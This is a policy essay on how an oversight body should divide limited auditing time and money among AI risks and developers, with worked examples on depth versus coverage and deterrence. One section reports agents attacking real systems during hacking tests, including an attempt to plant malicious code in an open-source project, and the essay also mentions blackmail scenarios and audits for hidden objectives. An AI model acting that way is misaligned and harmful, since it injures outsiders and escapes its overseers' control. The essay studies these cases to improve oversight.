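Auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this often happens unintentionally. Their survey of outside assessments up to December 2025 found that most of them measured what models can do. Few covered how companies manage risk, whether staff feel able to raise concerns, or how well a company polices its own platform.

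An auditor can ask a model 500 biology questions in an afternoon and report that it answered 83 per cent correctly. The figure allows comparison with other models, looks objective and requires little from the company. No comparable figure shows whether the head of safety could stop a launch that the chief executive wanted. To find that out, an auditor has to interview staff, read old emails and use judgement, and the company may dispute the conclusion.

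The procedure above could make the problem worse, because it gives a low score to risks that auditors are unlikely to detect. Officials should therefore score each risk before they look at which tests exist, and ask what a competent team could find using interviews and records as well as benchmarks. They should also set aside some of the time, perhaps a fifth, for questions that arise during the audit, because a company can satisfy a narrow audit while leaving its worst problem unaddressed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their scope for the same reason.

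Auditors can also state in their report which risks they left out and why. If they did not examine the company's internal agents because the company refused access, saying so helps readers who might otherwise take the omission as approval.

### When one fault affects several risks

Some faults deserve priority because fixing them reduces several risks at once. Weak security for the model weights is the clearest example, because a stolen model runs without any of its developer's safeguards.

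Suppose people would do 100 units of harm a year with Birch's model if nothing stopped them, its safeguards prevent 90 of those units, and there is a 20 per cent chance that thieves copy the weights and spread the model. Expected harm is 28 units, from an 80 per cent chance of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of 100. Halving the harm that gets past the safeguards would reduce expected harm to 24 units, while halving the chance of theft would reduce it to 19.

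If the initial chance of theft were 10 per cent, the two improvements would be worth the same, so at a well-protected company the auditors might do more good by testing safeguards. The calculation also assumes that thieves would share the model widely. A foreign intelligence agency would probably keep it to itself, so fewer criminals would use it, but there might be more espionage.

Theft of a model's weights matters less once people can download an equally good model. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if the weights of a more capable one are already public. Since the best open models trail the leaders by only a few months, tighter security at a developer behind the leaders may protect the public for only a very short time.

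Access records, which show who opened the model weights, are similarly useful. At a company that uses many AI agents, either an employee or an agent may have opened them, so an auditor can search the same logs for dishonest employees and misbehaving agents. Examining how a company decides to release a model can also reveal weaknesses that affect every risk on the list.

### Models acting without permission

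Likelihood is often the hardest score to set. In 2026, estimating it became less speculative for one important risk, that a model would attack outsiders without anyone asking it to. Researchers had previously relied mostly on invented scenarios, such as those in which Anthropic found leading models would resort to blackmail or corporate espionage.

On 28 July the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine hacking test of AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that some of the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to learn what criminals might achieve using them.

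Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 such instances, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The UK body knew of no resulting harm, but told Cyber Daily that it had not expected the agents' actions to be so extensive and severe. It had also mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

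The AI Security Institute published a closer study of Mythos 5's attack on the project in October. Supply-chain attacks like this one corrupt software that other programs depend on, so it could have affected people far beyond the project. According to Cyber Daily, the institute said it had not been clear until then that models trained to behave safely also needed explicit instructions not to trick people.

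In a similar case, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had gained access to real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

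The false belief does not fully explain the attacks. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic also pointed out that the models had kept to their assigned exercise and had not hidden their actions. It considered such behaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

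An official can now give this risk a higher score for likelihood, though not a precise one, because the attacks happened in hacking tests with safeguards off and are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. The official can raise the other scores with more confidence. Anthropic has published the edited transcript, so auditors can try the same situation on new models. Some remedies also take little work, such as checking that a test environment really is offline.

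An official who judged the likelihood of a risk from mandatory reports alone would probably have missed these incidents, because they don't seem to meet the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody was injured, and the models attacked outsiders rather than deceiving their developer to escape its controls.

### Rare catastrophes or present harms

Many auditors would spend their scarce time on catastrophic risks. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes the organisation's mission as reducing these risks. The legislators who wrote the state laws made a similar choice.

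Their case rests partly on scale. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, five times that of a harm certain to kill 200 people a year. A pandemic that large would also leave little room to learn from experience. Brundage and colleagues recall that the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Those deaths were terrible, but the country could still change its rules afterwards.

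The opposing view is that people are being hurt now, and that estimates of catastrophic risk are little better than guesses. If the true chance of the pandemic is 1 in 20,000, the expected toll falls to 50 deaths a year, and the certain harm is four times as bad. Nobody has the data to tell whether this probability or the higher estimate is right. Auditors who work on present harms can see whether complaints and injuries fall after a company follows their advice, whereas an auditor who prevents a pandemic will probably never know that they did.

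The state definitions omit emotional dependence and self-harm. Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI companions, is the obvious example of a product that raises these risks. Families have sued the company over the deaths of teenagers who used the service. An auditor with access to the company's records might have learned how many children were in distress, and what staff knew about it, before any family had reason to sue.

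Those who put catastrophes first reply that courts are better suited to such cases. The victims' families know they have been harmed, the conversations may survive as evidence, and a judge can make the company hand over internal documents. The threat of damages also gives other companies a reason to act without using any auditors' time. Liability works badly for a pandemic, because investigators might never trace it to a model and no developer could pay for the damage.

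Lawsuits are an incomplete remedy for deaths, because compensation cannot reverse them and a company that loses in court may not have enough money to pay every family. Some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, which makes payment even less certain.

But the lawsuits against Character.AI do not show that deep audits would have helped. The company was not a leading developer, so an official who put social harms first but audited only leading developers would not have audited it. Rules such as age checks for all companion services would have been more likely to cover it.

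Scarcity also creates less conflict between the two sides than one might expect, because they need different specialists, such as penetration testers to inspect a data centre and child psychologists to assess whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent. They compete mainly for money and for the time of the people who lead audits.

The argument from liability seems right for most visible harms, but a single death may be visible while only the company knows how many users are in danger. If a developer has millions of young users and refuses to publish figures on self-harm, a short examination of its internal data could prevent more harm than another month of biology tests. Otherwise, auditors should use deep audits mainly for dangers that outsiders cannot see and courts cannot put right.

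### Choosing two risks at Birch

Suppose the oversight body has six auditor-months for Birch. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. A team of three would therefore spend about three auditor-months on each risk, so the body can examine two risks. Officials score expected harm from 0 to 10 and guess the three fractions.

| Risk | Expected harm | Audit finds a fault | Birch fixes it | Nobody else deals with it | Specialist free | Score |
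|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | 8 | 70% | 80% | 70% | Yes | 3.14 |
| Agents acting without permission | 8 | 50% | 60% | 90% | Yes | 2.16 |
| Help with biological weapons | 9 | 50% | 60% | 50% | No | 1.35 |
| Help for criminal hackers | 7 | 60% | 40% | 50% | Yes | 0.84 |
| Dependence and self-harm | 6 | 50% | 70% | 30% | Yes | 0.63 |

The body chooses theft and agents acting without permission. Theft scores highest because it would defeat Birch's other safeguards, security specialists have mature methods for finding weaknesses, and Birch could tighten access within weeks. Agents come second mainly because hardly anyone outside Birch can see how it uses them. Biological weapons have the highest expected harm, but the officials assume a government institute already tests Birch's models for that risk.

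That assumption needs checking. If no government has tested the model, the chance that nobody else will deal with the risk might be 90 per cent, which would raise the score for biological weapons to 2.43. Biological weapons would then rank second, and the body should try to borrow a specialist before settling for the agents.

An official who distrusts the courts could also reach a different answer. Raising the same fraction for dependence and self-harm from 30 to 90 per cent lifts that risk's score to 1.89, just short of second place. If the official also raises its expected harm from 6 to 7, the score becomes 2.21 and dependence overtakes agents. The dispute over catastrophes and present harms can therefore change what auditors do at Birch, but only for someone who thinks both that the harm from dependence is worse and that hardly anybody else will deal with it.

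A scale from 0 to 10 also compresses large differences. Someone who believes that a biological attack would do a hundred times as much expected harm as dependence cannot express that with scores of 9 and 6. They should estimate deaths or money instead. Biological weapons would then probably come first, and the lack of a specialist would become the most urgent problem.

### Dividing the risks among auditors

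The risks that Birch's auditors leave out still need to be examined, and other organisations may be better placed to do it. Stein and colleagues advise private auditors to specialise in one or two areas, and would reserve the most critical tests for public bodies.

The most obvious tests to run are those that check whether a model can help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A good test must include the steps that weapon-makers find hardest, and the details of those steps may be classified. Even the questions and the answer key can be dangerous to publish. Private evaluators can use substitute questions of similar difficulty, as the EU code allows, but only people with access to the secret material can check whether the substitutes are realistic. Governments should therefore do this work themselves or closely supervise it.

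Specialist non-profits such as Apollo Research and METR are the natural choice for studying how models behave, especially whether they deceive people or evade controls, because they have worked on these questions for years and few commercial firms have comparable experience. Security firms should examine networks, passwords and data centres, where their ordinary skills apply. Apollo Research suggests leaving security audits to such firms or even to intelligence agencies, which know more about how foreign states steal secrets. But an agency might keep quiet about a weakness it could use against others.

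No group of AI auditors is obviously the best suited to examine social harms. Clinical psychologists, child-protection workers and consumer regulators probably understand these harms better than people who test models for hacking skills. The EU code mentions interviews, surveys and community consultation as ways to study effects on vulnerable people. Academic teams can do much of this work without secret information.

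When auditors divide the work, they may leave a risk unchecked. A security firm may check whether an outsider or an employee could copy the weights, while a non-profit checks whether the model tries to escape its controls. Each could assume that the other had checked whether an AI agent with an employee's permissions could copy the weights. A lead auditor can prevent this by tracing a complete theft from the first login to the final copy and asking who examined each step. Apollo Research would go further and have several auditors do the same task, because independent checks catch more mistakes. There are too few auditors to do this for any but the most serious risks.

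An auditor who tests a dangerous model must also be able to contain it. In this summer's incidents, the British institute had set up its own test badly, and an outside partner had built the environments in which Anthropic's models reached the internet. Before assigning a hacking test, an official should ask the auditor to show that the model cannot reach anyone outside the test.

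## Dividing a fixed budget between depth and coverage

The six auditor-months at Birch come out of a larger budget, and the oversight body has to decide how much of it one company should get. Audits reduce harm in two ways. Auditors may find a fault that the developer then fixes, which helps only at the developers they visit. The prospect of an audit may also stop a developer from cutting corners, which can help even at developers the auditors never reach. A good plan for finding faults can be a poor one for deterrence, so it is easier to work out the two effects separately.

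### Where the next dollar averts the most harm

When the aim is to find faults, each dollar should go where it averts the most harm. If another $100,000 would avert two units of harm at one developer and one unit at another, extra money should go to the first until the return there falls to the level elsewhere. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a paper on how firms should audit people who game their decisions, formally derives the same condition, that when several kinds of audit share a budget, the last dollar spent on each should be worth the same.

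Suppose an oversight body has $5.4 million and twelve developers to watch. Three leading developers have 100 units of preventable harm each, four followers have 30 each, and the other five have 5 each. A light audit (AAL-1) costs $0.45 million and averts 15 per cent of a developer's preventable harm. A deep audit (AAL-2) costs $1.5 million and averts 45 per cent. All these numbers are invented except the audit costs, which are based on rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues. The light audit cost is the middle of their published range, and the deep audit cost is a guess because their figure is "$1,000,000 or more".

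| Next step | Cost | Harm averted | Harm averted per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light audit of a leader | $0.45m | 15 | 33.3 |
| Deepening that audit | $1.05m | 30 | 28.6 |
| Light audit of a follower | $0.45m | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Deepening that audit | $1.05m | 9 | 8.6 |
| Light audit of another developer | $0.45m | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Deepening that audit | $1.05m | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Working down the table, the body first audits all three leaders lightly, then deepens those audits, and spends the remaining $0.9 million on light audits of two followers. This averts 144 units of harm. Light audits of all twelve developers would cost the same and avert 66.75 units, less than half as much. Five of those audits would together cost $2.25 million and avert less than four units.

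The result depends on how unevenly harm is spread across developers. If the same 445 units of harm were divided equally, about 37 per developer, light audits of all twelve would still avert 66.75 units, but three deep audits and two light ones would avert only about 61. Starting a light audit averts slightly more harm per dollar than deepening one, so when all developers are equally dangerous, an auditor averts more harm by spending the money on another developer.

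Followers may also be the most dangerous group, for instance because other examiners have already found most of the leaders' faults. If there are 20 units at each leader, 80 at each follower and 15 at each of the others, the best plan averts 123 units by auditing three followers deeply, and the fourth follower and one leader lightly.

| Plan, starting with the most dangerous | Leaders most dangerous | All equal | Followers most dangerous |
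|---|---|---|---|
| 12 light audits | 66.75 | 66.75 | 68.25 |
| 1 deep, 8 light | 94.5 | 61.2 | 85.5 |
| 2 deep, 5 light | 123 | 61.2 | 105 |
| 3 deep, 2 light | 144 | 61.2 | 123 |

The break-even point between depth and coverage follows from the two returns. A new light audit averts 15 per cent of a developer's harm for $0.45 million, or 33.3 per cent per million dollars. Deepening an existing one averts another 30 per cent for another $1.05 million, or 28.6 per cent per million. The body should therefore deepen its audit of developer A before starting on developer B if

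28.6 × A's harm > 33.3 × B's harm,

which is true whenever B's harm is less than about 86 per cent of A's. If A has 100 units and B has 80, deepen A. If B has 90, start on B. Since a body can't buy a third of an audit, it should use this rule to draw up a plan and then check the plan against a few alternatives, as in the table above.

Different prices would change the break-even point a lot. If light audits cost $0.6 million, the top of their published range, and deep ones cost $1 million, the bottom of theirs, the body should deepen A unless B is three times as dangerous. If light audits cost $0.3 million and deep ones $2 million, it should deepen A unless B is at least 35 per cent as dangerous. Even then, the leaders in the first example would get deep audits before any follower got a light one, because the followers are only 30 per cent as dangerous.

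Officials may also be wrong about which developers are dangerous. Suppose they audit the three leaders deeply and two followers lightly. If the followers are the dangerous ones, this plan averts 51 units, about 17 fewer than light audits of everyone. If the leaders are, it averts 77 more than light audits of everyone. Between these two possibilities, the deep plan is better as long as officials see at least an 18 per cent chance that the leaders are the dangerous ones. Officials can therefore be quite unsure of their ranking and still have reason to prefer the deep plan to wide coverage. They could still use the two light audits on the developers whose scores they trust least, and correct next year's ranking with the results.

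### How much a deep audit has to achieve

The 45 per cent is the least certain number in the example. Nobody has measured what share of preventable harm an audit averts at either level, so it is useful to calculate how far the figure could fall before the answer changes.

| Share of harm a deep audit averts | Deepen first unless the next developer's harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14% of the first's |
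| 30% | 43% |
| 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 100% |

When the leaders are most dangerous, three deep audits remain the best plan until the share falls to 24 per cent. Between 24 and about 17 per cent, two deep audits and five light ones are better, and below that it is best to audit everyone lightly. When the followers are most dangerous, light audits become the better choice at about 22 per cent. When harm is equal, light audits are better as long as the share is below 50 per cent. An official who thinks harm is concentrated in a few developers can therefore be right to choose deep audits even if the 45 per cent figure is badly wrong.

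The best evidence on the returns to depth comes from Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the audited model each auditor could access, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was. For two of the three tasks, they scored the auditors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

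One of these tasks was to detect a developer that had swapped a model's real response for its response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's final answers scored about 0.5 however many questions they asked. Seeing the model's raw score raised their result by 0.08, and two of the three internal layers raised it by another 0.05 to 0.06 each. The other task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Access to one internal layer raised the result by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with access to one layer and 100 conversations scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 conversations and no internal access.

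The remaining task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Asking more questions reduced the error substantially, but more internal access hardly reduced it. This makes sense because the unequal treatment appears in the model's answers, so the auditor only needs enough of them.

These are laboratory scores for detection, mostly on tiny models, so nobody can convert them into a share of harm averted. But they suggest that it is wrong to use the same figure for all risks. For discrimination, the deep audit's 45 per cent is probably far too high relative to the light audit's 15. For checking whether a developer has tampered with the evidence, the light audit's figure may need to be close to zero. Goyal and colleagues also found that the lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they were not trained on, averaging 0.67 instead of 0.99 with the most data and access.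 Greater depth may therefore help least against unanticipated risks.

A test with human auditors gives depth more support. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked teams that did not know the aim to investigate. Goyal and colleagues recount that a team with the weights and training data found the aim and a team limited to an API did not. The test covered only one model with one planted aim, and the automated auditor tested by Sheshadri and colleagues did best without examining the model's internals. Access to the training data may explain the difference.

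An oversight body can pay for a deep audit and still get a shallow one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. An oversight body that expects similar terms should enter a figure much closer to 15 per cent than to 45, whatever the auditors charge.

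Greater depth can also leave an auditing body knowing less about the industry. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) studied a similar tradeoff in testing AI models that write programs for computer-aided design. With a fixed budget, checking each program more thoroughly sometimes made the overall verdict on a model less reliable, because the testers could cover fewer tasks. This should worry an official who wants to know how common a fault is among twelve developers more than one who wants to prevent harm, for whom a fault at a leading developer matters more than the industry average.

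### When specialists run out before money

The body can apply the same method to any scarce resource by dividing the harm each step averts by the amount of that resource the step uses. Suppose a light audit needs one month of a security specialist's time, a deep audit needs six, and the body can find only twelve months in the year. The plan that averted 144 units would need twenty months, so it is no longer possible.

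A light audit of a leader averts 15 units per specialist-month, deepening it averts 6, and a light audit of a follower averts 4.5. Deepening a leader's audit still takes priority over auditing a follower, but the break-even has fallen from 86 to 40 per cent. The best feasible plan is one deep audit of a leader and light audits of the other two leaders and all four followers. It averts 93 units and leaves $1.2 million unspent. Two deep audits would use all twelve months and avert only 90 units.

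With a thirteenth specialist-month, the body could do two deep audits and one light one, averting 105 units. The spare $1.2 million averts nothing without more specialist time, so the body should be willing to pay far above the usual rate to borrow a specialist for that month.

A deep audit costs 3.3 times as much money as a light one, so a shortage of specialists favours coverage only if a deep audit also needs more than 3.3 times as many specialist-months. If a deep audit needed only three specialist-months, the break-even would rise to 100 per cent and the shortage would favour depth.

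### Why focused audits can deter more cheating

Unlike finding faults, deterring cheating has a threshold. A small chance of an audit may change nothing, while a slightly larger chance makes cheating unprofitable. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2004) shows that this threshold can justify inspecting one group more heavily than another even if the two are equally likely to break the rules.

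In one example, taxpayers can each gain $100 from a false claim and face a $1,000 penalty if audited. If the tax office has enough staff to audit 6 per cent of them, the expected penalty is $60 and everybody cheats. If it announces that it will audit only the half of taxpayers whose surnames begin with A to M, it can audit 12 per cent of that group. Their expected penalty rises to $120, so they stop cheating. The others still cheat, but the tax office has halved cheating without hiring anybody.

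AI developers could respond in the same way. Ten developers can each gain 3 by cheating, perhaps by skipping tests they promised to run, and each loses 10 if an auditor finds out. The loss includes fines, lost customers and the cost of putting things right. For the moment, assume that an audit always exposes cheating. A developer then cheats only if 3 is more than its chance of an audit multiplied by 10, so a 30 per cent chance is just enough to deter it. (Like Lando and Shavell, this counts a developer that would exactly break even as deterred.)

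With two audits a year, drawn at random from all ten developers, each has a 20 per cent chance of an audit and an expected loss of 2, so all ten cheat. If the body instead announces that it will draw the two audits from six named developers, each of the six has a 33 per cent chance and an expected loss of 3.3, so those six comply. With three audits a year, the body can draw from all ten again. Each then has a 30 per cent chance, and all ten comply.

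In the general version, Lando and Shavell look for the inspection rate at which each inspector prevents the most harm. An agency with too few inspectors to apply that rate everywhere should apply it to as large a group as it can and ignore the rest. In this example the rate is 30 per cent and the body has enough inspectors for an average of 20 per cent, so it can cover two-thirds of the ten developers, which rounds down to six. An agency with more than enough inspectors to apply the rate everywhere should give everyone some chance of an inspection, and it never needs more than two rates.

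The body has to announce which developers it will focus on, because a secret focus would not deter them. If it privately chose six, all ten would still assume a 20 per cent chance of being audited and cheat. A regulator that keeps its list confidential to preserve surprise therefore loses the benefit of having a list. It should publish the group and keep only the draw secret.

Focusing also loses its advantage if the body can hire more inspectors at a constant cost, because an audit rate that is worth its cost in one group is worth it in every group. In the example, the first two audits deter six developers, or three each, while the third deters another four. A body that can add a third audit team should therefore do so before working out how best to use two. Lando and Shavell expect capacity to be fixed mainly in the short run, while agencies train new staff, but for AI auditing that period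 could last several years.

The example also depends on every developer gaining the same amount from cheating. If the ten gains were instead spread evenly from 0.5 to 5, auditing two developers drawn from all ten would deter the four that gain 2 or less. Drawing the two from five developers chosen at random would raise the expected loss for those five to 4 and deter four of them on average, so focusing would deter no more developers. Focusing helps when many developers have similar gains that slightly exceed the expected loss under audits drawn from everyone. Such similar gains are plausible for companies racing to launch similar products, but nobody has measured them.

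### Starting with a few and adding more

A small group chosen for close attention can grow over time. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Kleiman describes "dynamic concentration", his name for a strategy he developed with Beau Kilmer. The enforcer concentrates on a few offenders until they comply, then uses the freed capacity to add more.

He illustrates the idea with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, which is less than $10, so both break it. Suppose the enforcer instead announces that if both offend, it will punish Al. Al complies because he would be certain to be punished if he didn't. Bob would then be the only offender and certain to be punished, so he complies too.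 The enforcer has stopped both without punishing anyone or gaining any capacity.

In principle, an oversight body could extend this to ten developers by publishing the order in which it would pursue them. But Kleiman's enforcer can see who has broken the rule and lacks only the capacity to punish everyone. An AI auditor usually has to do an audit to find out whether a developer has cheated, so checking honest developers uses up capacity too. Kleiman cites a probation programme called HOPE and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point as signs that the approach can work, but missed appointments and street dealing are much easier to see than a skipped safety test.

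Good behaviour would still free some capacity if auditors could examine familiar companies faster. Suppose a repeat audit takes half as long as the first. Once auditors have examined all six focused developers, keeping each at a 30 per cent chance of an audit takes the time of 0.9 full audits a year, down from 1.8. The remaining 1.1 is enough to add three more developers at the same chance. Once auditors have examined those three as well, they can add the tenth.

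This approach is slow. At a 30 per cent chance per year, a developer waits more than three years on average for its first audit, so reaching all ten this way could take most of a decade. The body could go faster if it found an easy way to spot likely cheating, such as protected reports from employees. It could then threaten a full audit of the suspect highest on its published list, which is much closer to what Kleiman describes.

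The order might also fail to persuade anyone. Either universal compliance or universal cheating can sustain itself, because a developer that cheats runs less risk when the enforcer has many others to deal with. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) cautiously designs audits for the worst of the possible outcomes. An oversight body with no record of carrying out its threats should probably do the same, and begin with a group small enough that it can deter each member whatever the others do.

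In *Strategic Enforcement*, Lemos and Stein propose pursuing only the worst violators at any given time, instead of a fixed group. Each violator then has a reason to improve enough to avoid being among the worst, and the standard rises as they all improve. This approach is attractive when the agency can easily compare violators. But AI developers could respond by hiding their faults, and a body that relied on public evidence to find the worst company might mostly reward good publicity.

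### The size of the fine

A larger penalty can substitute for auditors. If cheating developers lost 15 instead of 10, auditing two of the ten at random would deter them all, because a 20 per cent chance of losing 15 is an expected loss of 3. The legislature could make this change by amending one number, while the oversight body would otherwise have to find a third audit team.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives the standard formula, under which the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. If cheating causes $30 million of expected harm and auditors catch 30 per cent of cheats, the fine should be $100 million. When the law or the offender's wealth keeps the fine below this, too many people break the rule.

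The Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation is very small by this standard. The smallest company the audit requirement covers has revenue of just over $500 million a year, or nearly $10 million a week. If skipping some tests let it launch a week early and gain a tenth of a week's revenue, it would make almost $1 million. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is $300,000. If detection were certain, the fine would roughly cancel the gain from one week, but a two-week head start would still be profitable however many auditors the state had. Concentrating audits on fewer companies can't remove that profit, because the chance of an audit can't exceed 100 per cent.

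Such a law must therefore deter companies mostly through the threat of other losses, such as contracts, investors' confidence or the goodwill of their staff. A published finding may deter a company far more than the fine, which is a reason for auditors to state plainly in the public part of their report whether the company broke its commitments.

Polinsky and Shavell also consider prison, which costs society more than a fine, and conclude that it is worth using only once the fine has reached its limit. For an AI company, an order to delay a launch might serve a similar purpose. The loss from a delay also grows with the size of the business, so a developer that cheats to gain a month and risks losing three has little reason to cheat if the chance of detection is above a third, whether its revenue is $500 million or $50 billion.

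*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the "paradox of penalties", a result in some models where a larger penalty lowers the rate of auditing and leaves the rate of cheating unchanged. If the loss from getting caught rose from 10 to 20, a 15 per cent chance of an audit would deter as well as 30 per cent did before. Auditors who decide case by case whether an audit is worth the trouble would then do fewer, until cheating was about as attractive as before. The auditing body can avoid this by publishing an audit rate and keeping to it, even in years when it expects to find nothing.

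### When developers can move the work

Developers may find it easier to avoid an audit than taxpayers do, who rarely change their surnames to escape one. A company in the group that auditors focus on could give a risky project to a partner outside the group, or run the project in another country.

*Focusing Law Enforcement When Offenders Can Choose Location* (Friehe and Miceli, 2014) extends Lando and Shavell's model to people who choose both whether to offend and in which of two places, with a cost to travel. Shifting enforcement to one place deters some offenders there, but others go to the second place, where weaker enforcement also tempts people who would otherwise have obeyed the law. When travel costs are low and the offence does equal harm in both places, putting all enforcement in one place is never the best plan.

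In the ten-developer example, a company in the group of six gains 3 by cheating where auditors never look, so it will move the work there if moving costs less than 3. The body can make moving slightly less attractive by keeping each of the six at exactly a 30 per cent chance of an audit, which takes 1.8 audits a year on average, and spreading the remaining 0.2 over the other four. Each of the four then has a 5 per cent chance of an audit, so moving is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2.5. Extending audits to everything a company commissions, including work by subsidiaries and contractors, would probably help more.

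Friehe and Miceli find that some focus is worthwhile, even if offenders can move, when the offence does more harm in one place than in the other. Their example is speeding, which is worse on a residential street than in an industrial area. Leading AI developers are like the residential street if their models are the most dangerous. Auditing that pushes a careless project from a leader to a less capable partner may reduce harm, though not if the leader hands over its best model too.

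If an audit leads a company to strengthen its safeguards, some criminals will switch to a competitor's model, so the audit prevents less harm than officials would estimate from the company's own records. It still prevents some harm if the competitor's model is less useful to those criminals. Officials should subtract the displaced harm from each audit's estimated benefit before comparing developers, and subtract the most where an unaudited model is nearly as good.

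### When audits miss the cheating

So far, we have assumed that every audit exposes any cheating. Real audits can miss it, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* leaves imperfect audits for future work. We can easily include them in the example by multiplying the chance of an audit by the chance that the audit finds the cheating.

| Chance that an audit finds the cheating | Developers deterred by 2 audits | Developers deterred by 3 audits |
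|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 10 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 |
| 58% | 3 | 5 |
| 35.5% | 2 | 3 |
| Below 30% | 0 | 0 |

In each case the body names the largest group it can deter. The figures of 58 and 35.5 per cent are the success rates of the automated auditor tested by Sheshadri and colleagues, the first with its best tool and the second with ordinary conversation. They are not estimates of how often a human team would catch a dishonest company. But if real audits were similarly unreliable, two audits would deter two or three developers instead of six, and the body should name a much smaller group.

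Using several methods in one audit may help. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor summaries of conversations from Petri, a tool that runs preset test scenarios. The auditor's overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9 per cent. However, it identified models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the tool. It did worse on a trait it had usually found by conversation alone. A team with time for both approaches would probably catch more than either did.

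Whether depth or coverage deters more depends on the kind of cheating. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects a fault in a checked control 80 per cent of the time, so the chance of catching a given fault is 32 per cent in one yearly audit and about 69 per cent over three. The book concludes that better detection and better-chosen checks help more than adding auditors.

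A body with time for 40 such checks a year could check 8 controls at each of five developers, or all 20 controls at two developers drawn from the same five. Either plan gives each developer a 32 per cent chance of detection, which is enough to deter all five. If each fault is visible on its own and developers can't predict the checks, spreading the work thinly deters as well as concentrating it.

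The two plans are no longer equal when auditors have to combine evidence to detect cheating. To discover that a company hid bad test results, they may need to compare the logs with staff interviews and the published report. Eight disconnected checks could all miss the deception. Suppose the chance of exposing it were 45 per cent in a deep audit and 15 per cent in a light one, as in the first example. A light audit of every developer every year would make the expected loss from cheating 1.5, half of what developers gain from it, and would deter nobody. A guaranteed deep audit would raise the expected loss to 4.5 and deter any developer facing one.

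### Named developers or a lottery

The body with $5.4 million can afford three deep audits. It could promise them to the three leaders, or choose three developers at random from a pool of the leaders and one follower. Each developer in the pool would then have a 75 per cent chance of being audited and a 34 per cent chance of being caught if it cheats. If cheating gains a developer 3 and getting caught loses it 10, all four comply. Adding a fifth developer would cut the chance of detection to 27 per cent, and all five would cheat.

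The draw deters one more developer but sometimes sends auditors to the follower instead of a leader. If each leader has 100 units of preventable harm and the follower has 30, the draw lowers the expected harm averted by finding faults from 135 units to about 111. To make up for this, the threat of an audit alone would have to avert nearly 80 per cent of the follower's harm, which seems unlikely because many faults are honest mistakes that no threat would prevent. The body should therefore promise the audits to the leaders.

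If the fourth developer were as dangerous as the leaders, the draw would not reduce the number of faults found, and the auditing body would also deter a fourth developer.

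## Overseeing the developers left off the deep-audit list

If an oversight body announces that it will reserve its deep audits for the three leading developers, the other nine learn that they won't get one. Any of the nine that has been running safety tests mainly because an auditor might ask for the results can then stop running them.

Air pollution in American cities shows how people respond when they know that nobody is checking. Under the federal Clean Air Act, some monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a predictable schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found that the air was significantly dirtier on the other days. Polluters had held back briefly when a reading was due, especially in periods when the city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local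 governments helped to organise the reductions. A developer permanently off the deep-audit list doesn't face even the one-day-in-six check that these polluters did.

A fixed list also stops officials from finding out that they ranked the developers badly. If auditors visit only the three leading developers, they can find faults only there. After two years, the audit body might have recorded fifteen faults at the leaders and none elsewhere. The next official to rank the developers could easily conclude from this that the leaders are the most dangerous, even though the auditors never visited the others.

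### Choosing by judgement, by formula or by lot

The body can reduce both problems by sometimes auditing a developer that is not on the list. Officials could pick one that worries them, apply a formula to data on all nine, or choose one at random. Nobody has compared these methods on AI developers, but economists have studied their use in inspecting factories and other workplaces, where inspectors are also scarce.

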